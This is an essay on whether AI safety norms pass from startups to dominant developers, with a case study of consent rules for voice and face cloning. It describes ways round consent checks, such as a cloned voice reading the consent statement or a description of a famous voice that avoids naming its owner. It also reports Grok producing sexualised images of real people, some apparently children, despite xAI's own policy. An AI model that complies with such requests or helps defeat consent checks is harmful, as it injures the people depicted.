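# Whether safety norms spread from small AI firms to large ones

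## How a norm could pass from small developers to large ones

A safety norm in artificial intelligence (AI) is a shared expectation about what a responsible developer does to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. Examples include asking people for permission before copying their voices and letting outsiders test a model before release. Many of these practices began as a pledge or published rule from a startup, a consortium or a civil society group, and legislatures have since made some of them compulsory.

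A safety practice that stops at a startup with a few thousand customers prevents little harm, because most people use AI through a few companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Seven practices show what happened when smaller organisations moved first: asking for consent before copying a voice or face; codes of conduct for child safety and for synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI generates or alters); labels that record where a picture came from; licences that forbid harmful uses of open models; published frameworks for testing the most capable models; testing by outside evaluators; and pledges to withhold a model or to stop or slow its development. Social scientists have studied how norms spread among states, schools and food companies, and their theories lead to different predictions about whether a large AI company would copy a small one.

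### Who counts as small, and when

The originator of a norm is the startup, consortium or civil society group that first stated or practised it. A dominant developer is a company that, at the date in question, leads in AI models or in the platforms that distribute AI output. Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. An originator is often a norm entrepreneur, but a startup that follows its own rule without lobbying anyone is not.

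A firm's size is best measured at the time of its first pledge, because some firms that made early pledges have since grown much larger. OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, when it was a small research laboratory. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for testing and securing its models, when it was still far smaller than Google. Both are now dominant developers. Classifying them by their present size would attribute their early pledges to large firms and leave hardly any examples of a norm that began at a small firm and spread widely. Even at the time of its first pledge, a laboratory with several hundred staff and wealthy investors is small only in comparison with a firm like Google. It is far larger than a five-person startup and can get the attention of journalists and officials.

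### Adoption by others, or growth of the originator

A practice can become common because other firms adopt it or because the firm that started it grows. Suppose a startup with 2 per cent of users follows a rule that no rival follows. If two large rivals with 50 per cent of users between them adopt the rule, it covers 52 per cent. If the startup instead grows to 52 per cent and no rival adopts the rule, coverage is the same and users may notice no difference, but the rule has not spread from one company to another. The startup's growth shows only that the rule did not stop it from succeeding.

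The routes can also combine, when the firm that started a norm grows large and rivals then copy it. In that case the norm spreads from one dominant developer to another, which gives less support to the hope that a startup can change an industry while it is still small. Growth can also make the norm more expensive to follow. A company with no dangerous model loses nothing by promising to withhold one, but keeping that promise may cost it billions a few years later.

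### Why a small firm would go first

The simplest reason for a small developer to promote a safety norm is that it believes in the norm. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) found it very difficult to explain why people promote new norms without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Similarly, the business scholars Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009) write in *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids* that idealists often run green startups. These startups have two advantages over established firms. They have no older products that could lose sales to a cleaner one, and they are more credible when they present themselves as part of the solution because they did not cause the problem.

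Credibility has commercial value. A young company that asks a hospital or a publisher to trust an unfamiliar product needs legitimacy, meaning a general belief that its conduct is proper, and a strict public rule is an inexpensive way to gain some. The rule may also attract the customers who care most about the issue. A founder may have several of these motives at once without being able to rank them.

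Small firms face outside pressure too. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups in the United States about the demands of investors, clients and regulators. Many called "AI" a buzzword but still used it in their marketing. One said outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90 per cent, so the company would switch if necessary from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy, a looser measure that counts a result as correct if the right answer is among the model's five best guesses. Another had trained a model on varied, realistic data and looked worse in comparisons with rivals who used easier data.

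The same people described careful work inside their companies, including data checks, evaluations suited to the task and, in one case, validation by academic collaborators. By their own account, their practice was better than their sales talk, whereas critics of corporate ethics usually look for practice that falls short of what companies claim. Some also refused to give in to pressure. They turned away investors whose aims differed from theirs or used crowdfunding to keep control, and one company declined work that clients had asked for. One of them said that being able to decline money was a luxury.

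Most of the entrepreneurs endorsed privacy rules, sometimes as an advantage over slower competitors, and they tended to adopt privacy protections even where strict laws did not yet apply to them. But those who discussed the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical products mostly found it burdensome, and some looked for loopholes or worked in grey areas. Winecoff and Watkins did not intend their sample to represent AI startups in general, and the entrepreneurs were describing their own conduct. Still, the interviews give a reason for caution about crediting any startup with originating a norm, because it may have taken the norm from a client, an investor or a law it expected.

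### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a habit, because people approve of those who keep a norm and disapprove of those who break it. People therefore tend to justify their behavior when a norm applies, and their justifications are evidence that the norm exists. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them. A large AI company that publishes its reasons for not following a practice likewise concedes that people expect the practice. Silence is harder to interpret, because it can mean that nobody expects the practice or that everyone takes it for granted.

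Their theory divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a few states to lead. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross and persuaded military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. States adopt the norm without much pressure from their own citizens, because they want legitimacy, want to conform, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop arguing about it.

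"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" reviews evidence that norms rarely reach a tipping point, after which adoption speeds up, before about a third of states have adopted them. Its main example is women's suffrage. By 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention, twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, had granted women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland went first, and the United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later, which suggests that small AI firms might also adopt a norm before large ones.

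A norm needs support from critical states as well as from enough states overall. Critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain produced land mines, so their backing in 1997 changed the prospects of a ban, while backing from a country that neither made nor used mines might have made no difference. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, since the cascade went ahead even though the United States refused the land mine treaty.

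The life cycle's threshold of a third means little in AI, since a third of six leading developers is two. The idea of a critical member applies much better. If a hundred startups promise not to release a dangerous model, the promise will achieve little while one leading developer releases one. So if the life cycle describes AI, a small firm's norm should stay marginal until a critical developer adopts it, and then spread quickly to companies that had shown no interest in it.

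The theory also predicts that clear, specific norms will spread further than vague ones. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that campaigns succeed most widely when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and when few steps separate cause from effect. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded and the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, did not. Rules against sexual images of children should therefore spread further among AI companies than rules about catastrophes that have not happened and whose causes experts dispute.

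One weakness of the model is that, as the two authors admit, nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict where it will. Another is that their cycle ends at internalisation, so it leaves out the decline of established norms, though they do say that many norms never reach the tipping point. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a post on a political science blog, describes how Ryder McKeown added a stage of "norm regress" to the model, using American revisions of the ban on torture. If McKeown is right, a norm that an AI company has followed for years can still break down, and a study that stops at the date of adoption will miss it.

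### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists ask instead why organisations in one field resemble each other so closely, a tendency they call isomorphism. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) distinguish coercive, mimetic and normative processes. Coercion comes from anyone with power over an organisation, including a state that can punish it or a customer that will buy only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure arises when managers who do not know what works copy those who seem to know. Normative pressure comes mainly from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and carry them from job to job.

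*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how the American public television station WNET came under several of these pressures at once. The Reagan administration had cut the public money on which WNET relied, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with control from the top, and it came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees across the frontier, because the firms spread a few models of organisation across the country.

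This theory is mostly discouraging for a small AI firm trying to spread a new norm. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of some forty years of research, reports that organisations tend to copy peers that are similar to them, successful or prestigious. Large developers seldom see startups as any of these. The theory therefore predicts that small firms will copy large ones, and that a large developer adopting a startup's practice will be responding to a law, a big customer or another large developer. Hiring is one clear exception. A study in the same review found that an elite bank imitated the firms from which it had recruited executives, as well as highly prestigious ones. Researchers often move between AI companies, and a small laboratory with famous staff may have prestige out of proportion to its revenue.

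The theory has proved hard to test. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that researchers have never agreed on how organisations should become alike, or how to measure it. In one study of British public bodies, two measures gave opposite impressions. Most bodies complied with the pressures on them, but they converged much less on a common practice. Two AI companies could likewise both comply by publishing a safety policy, yet test their models in quite different ways.

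### Adoption on paper

By 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan were using the term "decoupling" for the gap between policy and practice. In their account, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise, organisations face demands from society that conflict with efficient work or with each other, and some respond by adopting the structure that outsiders expect while carrying on as before. A company might appoint a safety board, publish its terms of reference and never send it an important decision. Decoupling works only as long as people trust that the company does what it says, so organisations that decouple will try to avoid close inspection, or at least to control it.

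If this theory holds for AI, published safety policies should spread faster and further than the work they describe. Large developers should also resist giving outside evaluators real access more than they resist any other norm, because inspection exposes decoupling, the gap between a company's policies and its practice. On this theory, a company that invites inspection and lets the evaluator publish is unlikely to be pretending to follow its policies.

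Companies sometimes adopt a norm on paper first and follow it in practice later. One of the older studies in the review found that US laws on equal employment led organisations to change their formal structures first and their practice afterwards, even though the organisations had a large say in what compliance meant. A hollow policy may give employees and critics something to hold the company to later. The date of observation therefore matters, because a developer that was decoupling its policy from its practice in its first year may have stopped by its third.

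### Those who defend the old norm

Theories of norm entrepreneurs pay more attention to people who want change than to those who do not. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls those who resist change antipreneurs and argues that they have tactical and strategic advantages when the existing norm is well entrenched. In AI, the older norm is that developers may release what they have built when they like and answer for any harm afterwards. Its defenders can preserve it by delaying change, for example through a committee that never reports, without persuading anyone to act differently.

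Bloomfield describes a spectrum from antipreneur to entrepreneur that also includes the "competitor entrepreneur" and the "creative resister". A dominant developer could occupy any of these positions, and might praise a norm in public while its lobbyists oppose a law that would enforce it. One would therefore expect entrenched companies to oppose, openly or quietly, norms that cost them money, and norms that threaten no large firm's product to spread to large firms more easily. Bloomfield also argues that scholars have concentrated on the promoters of change, which has biased their choice of cases. Research on AI norms risks the same bias, because a startup's forgotten pledge leaves little evidence.

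### Large firms as originators

Some research treats large firms as the pioneers of norms. *The Role of Business in Global Governance*, by Flohr, Rieth and colleagues, describes corporations as norm entrepreneurs that write rules as well as obey them. Wolf and Schwindenhammer, who co-wrote that book, give environmental reporting as an example in *Vom Business Case zum Public Case* (2011). In the early 1990s, BASF, Ford, Shell and several other companies began to publish environmental and sustainability reports. From 1999 they tested the first guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, which set a standard for such reports. This helped make it seem improper for companies not to report.

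The researchers searched six international schemes of self-regulation and found 256 companies that had helped to set or develop norms. Only ten did so systematically, including BP, Deutsche Bank, Shell and Tata. All ten were large, were watched by campaigners and the public, and operated across countries with uneven regulation. Such companies want their competitors to face the same rules and the public to accept their business, and they prefer schemes that leave them flexibility.

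If AI works the same way, prominent companies will start norms themselves when they face scrutiny and laws that differ between jurisdictions, regardless of whether a startup made a pledge first. But the sample came from schemes in which multinationals take part, so it was very unlikely to include a startup of twenty people. The study shows that large firms can originate norms and explains what might lead them to do so, but it provides no evidence on whether small firms can.

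### Ambitious newcomers, slower incumbents

The most directly relevant theory comes from the study of green business. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen call the newcomers Davids and the established firms Goliaths, and describe four phases. First, idealistic startups launch a product with high environmental or social standards and serve a small group of devoted customers. Leading premium brands notice the growth and add a small line of their own. Then a new kind of startup enters, backed by professional investors and seeking growth. Finally, mass-market companies enter, lower costs and reach far more people, as Walmart did when it began to sell organic food.

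When established firms adopt a norm, they want less ambitious standards than the pioneers do. They also want the standards written down and fixed, partly because they lack the pioneers' reputation and need a label to make their claims credible. Kraft, for example, entered the market for ethically sourced goods under the Rainforest Alliance label, which let it avoid the stricter terms of the Fair Trade Labelling Organisation, including minimum prices and long-term contracts. The Fair Trade body, one of the originators, later relaxed some of its own standards under pressure from such competing schemes.

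A dominant AI developer that follows this pattern will adopt a startup's norm late and in weaker form, often through an industry standard it helped to write, but will still protect more people than the startup could. It might also offer a rival standard with easier terms, and the startup would then have to choose between keeping its stricter norm and staying relevant. The comparison with fair trade coffee is imperfect because coffee buyers can see the label and pay extra for it. Many AI safety norms protect people who are not customers, such as someone whose voice a stranger copies, and who therefore cannot reward a careful company by buying from it. The evidence for this pattern also consists largely of case studies from four fields: fair trade, organic food, green electricity and small loans to the poor.

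### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that one company's safer practice can push its rivals to match it, which he calls a race to the top. His latest statement of this argument is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). A race to the top means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using market-like forces to spread it, rather than building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

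Norms spread mainly through recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on companies. Rivals can also simply adopt published safety techniques, and detailed public accounts of risk improve society's oversight.

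The sociologists describe staff as carriers of norms. The bank in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, for example, copied companies whose executives it had hired. In Amodei's account, companies copy a rival because of people they failed to hire. If this mechanism is real, norms should spread first among companies that compete for the same researchers, and they should be norms that researchers care about and can see from outside. The mechanism would do little to spread a rule that matters to actors or children's charities but that engineers don't raise in job interviews.

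Amodei adds that the race works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards. In a footnote, he says it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Small developers are seldom in the lead, so on his account a startup's norm should gain most of its influence after the startup has grown. But he concedes that a safety-minded company that pulls ahead also speeds up the whole field.

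The claim comes from an interested party. The essay's passage on recruitment doesn't identify a practice, a rival or a date, and people inside the companies that lost the recruits would have to confirm it. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, in which companies drop precautions to keep up. Competition for recruits could encourage precautions at the same time as competition for customers discourages them.

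### Levels of uptake

Several of these theories depend on the difference between praising a norm and following it, so the term "adoption" is too imprecise. A dominant developer's possible responses fall into five levels. In a hypothetical example, a startup called Alder promises to publish an account of every serious accident involving its models within fourteen days, and a company called Boreal has a thousand times as many users.

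| Level | What the dominant developer does | Boreal's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Makes no response | Keeps its accidents private and never mentions Alder's rule |
| Endorsed | Signs or praises the norm in general terms | Signs a joint statement that developers ought to disclose accidents |
| Written into policy | Publishes a rule that binds its own staff | Publishes a rule with a fourteen-day deadline and names the officer responsible |
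| Practised | Acts on the rule in ordinary conditions | Publishes reports on time for a year, including for accidents that nobody outside had noticed |
| Kept when costly | Follows the rule when it loses money, time or advantage by doing so | Has a bad accident a week before its biggest launch, reports it on time and loses a major customer |

Decoupling, in which a firm adopts a policy but does not follow it, falls between the third level and the fourth. If a journalist finds two accidents that Boreal never reported, that is evidence of decoupling. Boreal's own statement that it follows its policy does not show whether it does. The top level can be assessed only when Boreal must give something up to keep the rule. Until then, nobody can know whether it would, and "practised" is the highest level anyone can fairly assign.

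Companies need not go through the levels in order. The United States, China, Russia and India all opposed the land mine treaty, but Bloomfield notes that they later largely conformed to it, especially by not selling mines. Boreal might similarly refuse to sign anything, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, but still publish reports of its accidents. It might also slip back by letting its reports lapse or by deleting the deadline when it revises the policy.

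A level also doesn't measure how much of the original norm has survived. If Boreal allows itself ninety days and reports only the accidents it considers material, it has written a norm into policy, but a weaker one than Alder's, as the example of large food companies would suggest.

Legal requirements need to be considered separately. If a legislature orders all developers to report accidents, Boreal's reports after that date show that it obeyed the statute, but they are little evidence of whether it accepted the norm. What Boreal did before the requirement still counts, so the dates of both matter.

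### Signs that one firm influenced another

Boreal's policy may resemble Alder's and owe it nothing. Four signs help to tell influence from coincidence.

The first test of influence, and the easiest to pass, is timing: Alder must have adopted the norm before Boreal did, and early enough for Boreal to have known about it. Timing can rule out influence but can't establish it, because both companies may have been reacting to the same accident at a third company. Published dates can also mislead, since a large company may spend a year drafting a policy in private before a faster startup announces its own.

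Similar wording is stronger evidence of copying when the wording is unusual. A shared claim to take safety seriously is weak evidence because every company makes it. If Boreal chooses the same fourteen days as Alder and uses an odd definition of "serious accident" that nobody had used before Alder, the match is probably not chance. But both companies could have taken the wording from a shared source, such as a trade association's template or the same law firm.

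Boreal might also admit the influence in its policy or in testimony, or a former employee might describe it. Such an admission would be strong evidence, much stronger than a claim from Alder, which would like the credit. The lack of an admission is only weak evidence against copying, because companies seldom say publicly that they took an idea from a competitor.

The hardest condition to meet is that no other explanation is better. The alternatives include law, scandal, government pressure, the demands of large customers and independent invention. If a regulator circulated a draft rule on accident reports in March, and every large developer published a policy in April, including those that had never heard of Alder, the draft rule would explain the policies better than Alder's influence would. Often several causes will combine. If a scandal creates a sudden need for a rule and Boreal's managers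 adopt the one Alder has already written, the scandal explains the timing of Boreal's policy and Alder's rule explains its contents.

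## Consent before copying a person's voice or face

The rule against using someone's voice or face without permission is older than the software that copies them. In 1988 a US appeals court held that the singer Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement that used a singer hired to imitate her. Actors and models have long signed contracts about how a producer may use their performances. The startups that began to sell voice and face cloning in the late 2010s had to decide whether to apply the rule to their own customers, and whether to build it into the product so that customers could not simply ignore it. A large developer that later did the same may have copied a startup or followed its own lawyers' advice.

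### What the startups promised

Lyrebird, which three doctoral students founded in Montreal, at first warned the public about misuse of its software but had no consent rule. In 2017 it introduced software that could imitate a voice from a one-minute sample, and demonstrated it with a synthetic conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* reported that the company's ethics statement cautioned that people could use the software to tamper with evidence or assume someone else's identity. Biometric Update quoted another passage, about fraud and "misleading diplomats". Lyrebird sought to address these risks by making everyone aware that "copying the voice of someone else is possible", and it presented the public release of its technology as part of that effort.

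The consent rule came two years later. Descript, which makes podcast-editing software, merged with Lyrebird and in September 2019 announced Overdub, a feature that lets podcasters correct a recording by typing the missing words. Descript promised that "you can only use Overdub on your own voice" and credited Lyrebird's team with the method of enforcing this. Users had to read randomly generated sentences aloud, so nobody could train a model on old recordings of another person. Descript also told users on its ethics page, which Digital Trends quoted, that "you should own and control the use of your digital voice". That sentence is still in the current ethics statement, but Descript has loosened the rule. It now allows any voice whose owner has given verbal consent, so a producer may clone a consenting presenter's voice, which the original rule forbade.

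Synthesia, a London company that makes videos with artificial presenters, by contrast made its position on consent firmer. In September 2019 it called on its website for public awareness and for "technological security mechanisms to ensure all content created is consensual", according to FEED Magazine's *Deep fakes get respectable*. Synthesia later promised in *AI Research*, "We will never re-enact someone without their explicit consent." The promise covers politicians and celebrities, even in satire.

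Respeecher, a Ukrainian company that converts one speaker's voice into another's for films, has published two versions of its consent rule. Its *Ethics & Public Policies* requires a signed agreement for every voice replication. In its statement of principles, the company promises only that it won't use a private person's or an actor's voice without permission, and it allows non-deceptive uses of the voices of historical figures and politicians such as Richard Nixon. A documentary maker could use Respeecher, but not Synthesia, to have a dead president read a speech.

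D-ID (2021), an Israeli company that animates photographs of faces, was the clearest norm entrepreneur of the group because it tried hardest to recruit others. It issued its pledge as "a call for others in the industry to adopt it", but its own commitment to consent was the weakest. D-ID pledged to "do our best" to ensure that contracts with actors respected their privacy and consent, and in another version it expected customers to obtain third parties' consent "if so required". Its advisers included Richard Purcell, a former chief privacy officer of Microsoft, and Debra Farber, who had worked on privacy at Amazon. They carried standards from large companies to a small one, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's expectation that professionals carry standards between organisations.

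These promises suited the companies' customers. A bank that buys training videos, for example, does not want a supplier known for fake videos of celebrities. Synthesia's *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024) explains that the company sells subscriptions to businesses, so trust matters more to it than to a service that depends on advertising and attention.

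### How a consent check works

Microsoft has documented its procedure in more detail than most. Custom Neural Voice, its service for building a synthetic voice, is open only to customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team. Microsoft's *Limited Access* requires them to register and state how they will use the voice, and Microsoft must approve each use. The customer gives the voice actor a document explaining the technology and obtains the actor's written permission.

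The actor then records a set statement that gives the actor's and customer's names and acknowledges that the customer will use the recordings to make a synthetic version of the actor's voice. The customer uploads the statement and types in both names, which Microsoft says must match those in the recording. Speaker verification software then estimates whether the statement and the training recordings are in the same person's voice. The customer can start training the model only after the statement passes, and Microsoft keeps both the statement and the finished model.

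People at Microsoft therefore review the customer and the purpose, while software checks the voices. It is less clear how often the software does this. Liao (2021) wrote in *Build a natural custom voice for your brand* that Microsoft "will use" the recording to verify the speaker, but in the terms of service Microsoft only reserves the right to do so.

For faces, Synthesia begins work on an avatar only after checking that the person requesting it is the person in the footage, a step it compares to the identity checks banks run on new customers. Software and human reviewers then screen every video before release. This covers a problem that a consent check can't, since someone who agreed to become an avatar may still object to what a customer makes it say.

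A fraudster who has already cloned a woman's voice with a less careful product can have the clone speak a fixed consent statement, then submit it with a genuine recording of her. Speaker verification would offer little protection, since both files sound like her. Lyrebird's random sentences stop anyone who has only old recordings, and Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a similar "voice consent gate" with new sentences for each session. But a clone that can say anything on demand can say those sentences too, and a user who runs an open model on a private computer can delete the check altogether.

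The easiest way to evade a consent check is to choose a supplier that requires less. Speechify's *Ethical voice cloning starts with consent, enforced by design* describes a developer interface that requires a consent record to create a voice, but the record consists of the speaker's full name and email address. A customer can enter both without the speaker's knowledge. Runway's *Voice verification*, by contrast, describes a check in which the user reads aloud a short script confirming ownership and granting consent.

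These checks often protect people who are not customers of any cloning company. Fortune (2024) reported that somebody had cloned Olga Loiek's likeness to make statements that she "would never condone" and found especially offensive because of the war in Ukraine. She had no account to close or contract to enforce, and could only call for stricter regulation.

### Microsoft goes first among the large developers

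Microsoft opened a preview of Custom Neural Voice in September 2019, the same month Descript announced Overdub. In February 2021, Microsoft made the service generally available, which meant approved customers could use it commercially. That release included speaker verification, about seventeen months after Descript described its own check.

Microsoft was stricter than the startups in one respect. Its code of conduct banned imitating politicians' voices even with their consent, Wright (2021) reported. In 2022 the company narrowed access further to match a revised internal standard for responsible AI, according to *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access*.

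The dates make it possible that Microsoft learned from Descript and Lyrebird, but there is little other evidence that it did. Microsoft's set statement doesn't resemble the startups' wording, and matching a known sentence to studio recordings is a different method from having people read random sentences. Eric Boyd, a Microsoft vice president, gave another account in Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, saying the company had run studies and talked with "the voice acting industry and ethicists in the field". Voice actors had their livelihoods to protect. Early customers such as AT&T, which used the service for a talking Bugs Bunny, also needed approval from whoever owned the character. These interests, together with the fear of deepfakes that Microsoft gave as a reason, explain the policy well enough without any influence from a startup.

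The rule was also easy for Microsoft to adopt. The actor who voiced Bugs Bunny recorded about 2,000 phrases in a studio. Hardly anyone could have made such recordings without the speaker's cooperation, so recording one more sentence added only a few seconds. Five years later, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a model that needs only 5 to 60 seconds of audio, which anybody can take from an online video. The company says that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with it. Although the technology no longer requires the speaker's cooperation, Microsoft has kept the rule. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*, customers must still apply for access and upload a recorded statement from the speaker.

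### OpenAI and Voice Engine

In late 2022 OpenAI built Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from a single 15-second sample. It used the model for ChatGPT's preset voices but did not let the public make new ones. In March 2024 OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* described a trial with a few partners. The partners had to obtain "explicit and informed consent from the original speaker" and tell listeners that the speech was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI thought any wide release should include a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

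The startups had a real opportunity to influence OpenAI in this case. HeyGen, a video-avatar startup, was one of the trial partners. OpenAI, D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia had also been launch partners of the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media (Voica, 2024, *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study on responsible use*). In its announcement, however, OpenAI credited no startup with the consent terms. It mentioned feedback from government, media, entertainment, education and civil society, as well as its own voluntary commitments and the risks of an election year. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The startups may well have helped shape the terms, but the election is a better explanation for OpenAI's decision to hold the product back.

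That decision cost OpenAI revenue, because smaller companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning to anyone with a credit card. It is the closest OpenAI's record comes to keeping this norm when doing so lost money, although nobody outside the company knows how much.

Less than two months later, the actress Scarlett Johansson said that "Sky", one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded eerily like her, and that she had turned down an offer to voice the product. OpenAI replied that it had hired a different actress and had never meant to imitate Johansson, but it withdrew the voice. Sony AI's *Not My Voice!* (2024) described outrage among creators, and VentureBeat still mentioned the episode when it covered OpenAI's next voice models. If OpenAI's account is right, the dispute was about resemblance, as in Bette Midler's case, and a consent recording would not have prevented it because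 the woman who recorded Sky had consented.

OpenAI now offers custom voices made from recordings, though only to eligible customers who contact its sales team. The speaker must read a fixed consent sentence, and the upload fails if they depart from the script. The voice sample must come from the same person. But OpenAI also lets every API customer create a voice from a written description of its accent, pitch and texture, without a consent recording. It tells users not to request an imitation of a named person, but a patient user could still describe a famous voice without naming its owner, so the problem Johansson raised remains.

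### Sora 2 and the limits of opting in

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app was designed to require consent from living people before using their likeness. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves reading out numbers and turning their heads, then chose who could use their likeness. They could later withdraw permission and delete videos in which they appeared. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the identity check within a day.

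The early dispute over opting out mainly concerned fictional characters. Shortly before the launch, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that studios would have to ask OpenAI to exclude their copyrighted work. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised copyright owners more control, similar to the opt-in system people already had for their likenesses.

OpenAI had exempted historical figures from its likeness rules, much as Respeecher does. Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October OpenAI suspended depictions of him at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of other dead public figures could ask for their exclusion, which in effect made the rule for the dead opt-out. Living actors also appeared in videos, and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies,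 in which it expressed regret for unintended videos of Cranston and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

An estate, a union and agencies with lawyers objected in public, and OpenAI changed course within three weeks of the launch. No startup was involved. This is good evidence that pressure from people with legal claims gets a large developer to act quickly. People without agents had to rely on the settings in the app.

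### Google and Meta

Google Cloud sells a service called Instant Custom Voice that imitates a speaker from about ten seconds of audio. The speaker must record a consent sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent to", and Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* does not let customers substitute their own wording. The English sentence is identical to OpenAI's except for the company name. The match is unlikely to be chance, so probably either one company copied the other or both took the sentence from a common source. This is the strongest textual sign of influence in this case, and it connects two dominant developers. Google Cloud's instructions describe the recording as a way to comply with legal and ethical requirements, which again suggests that lawyers were involved.

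In October 2025, Google began to offer YouTube creators a tool that finds videos containing AI copies of their faces, so that they can request removal. The tool helps creators after the copying has happened, and they have to object themselves.

Meta's conduct has varied from product to product. In June 2023 it declined to release Voicebox, a speech model, because of the risk of misuse. For a public demonstration of its successor, Audiobox, it required anyone adding a voice to read prompts that changed quickly, which made old recordings hard to use. The method closely resembles the one Lyrebird's team devised, but banks use similar tests to check that a customer is present, so this is weak evidence that Meta copied Lyrebird. In 2024 Meta paid Judi Dench, John Cena and other actors to use their voices in its assistant.

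In August 2025, however, Reuters found that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots posing as Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and other celebrities who had not given permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some of the chatbots produced realistic pictures of the stars in lingerie. Meta removed about a dozen of them and said it had failed to enforce its own policies. Although Meta had sought consent from the actors it hired for a product of its own, it neglected consent on a service where users supplied the material.

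### Small companies without the safeguard

The startups that published consent rules were not typical of their industry. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing non-profit, assessed voice cloning from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio and looked for technical barriers to doing so without the speaker's knowledge.

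Four of the six products, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, had no such barrier. Users typically only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had measures that made misuse harder. Six products are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole market, and companies can change their sign-up pages quickly. The test is still more informative than the companies' promises, because the researchers tried to do what the companies say they forbid.

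The result weakens the idea that small firms lead and large ones follow. By 2025 a customer of Microsoft or OpenAI faced a stricter check than a customer of most of the startups that Consumer Reports examined. Competition is a likely reason. A small company whose main product is voice cloning loses sales with each extra step at sign-up, whereas Microsoft can turn away thousands of small customers with little effect on its revenue.

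### Grok and the undressing of real people

The most serious breach of the norm came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly under the women's pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

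xAI already had a rule against this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses, yet its product made sexualised ones on request. That is decoupling of policy from practice on a scale that anyone with an X account could observe.

xAI restricted Grok in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. The following week X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then submitted photographs of themselves and one another to Grok, with prompts warning that the subjects did not consent. Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. Refusing had become normal among xAI's largest rivals,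 but their example had not been enough to make xAI do the same.

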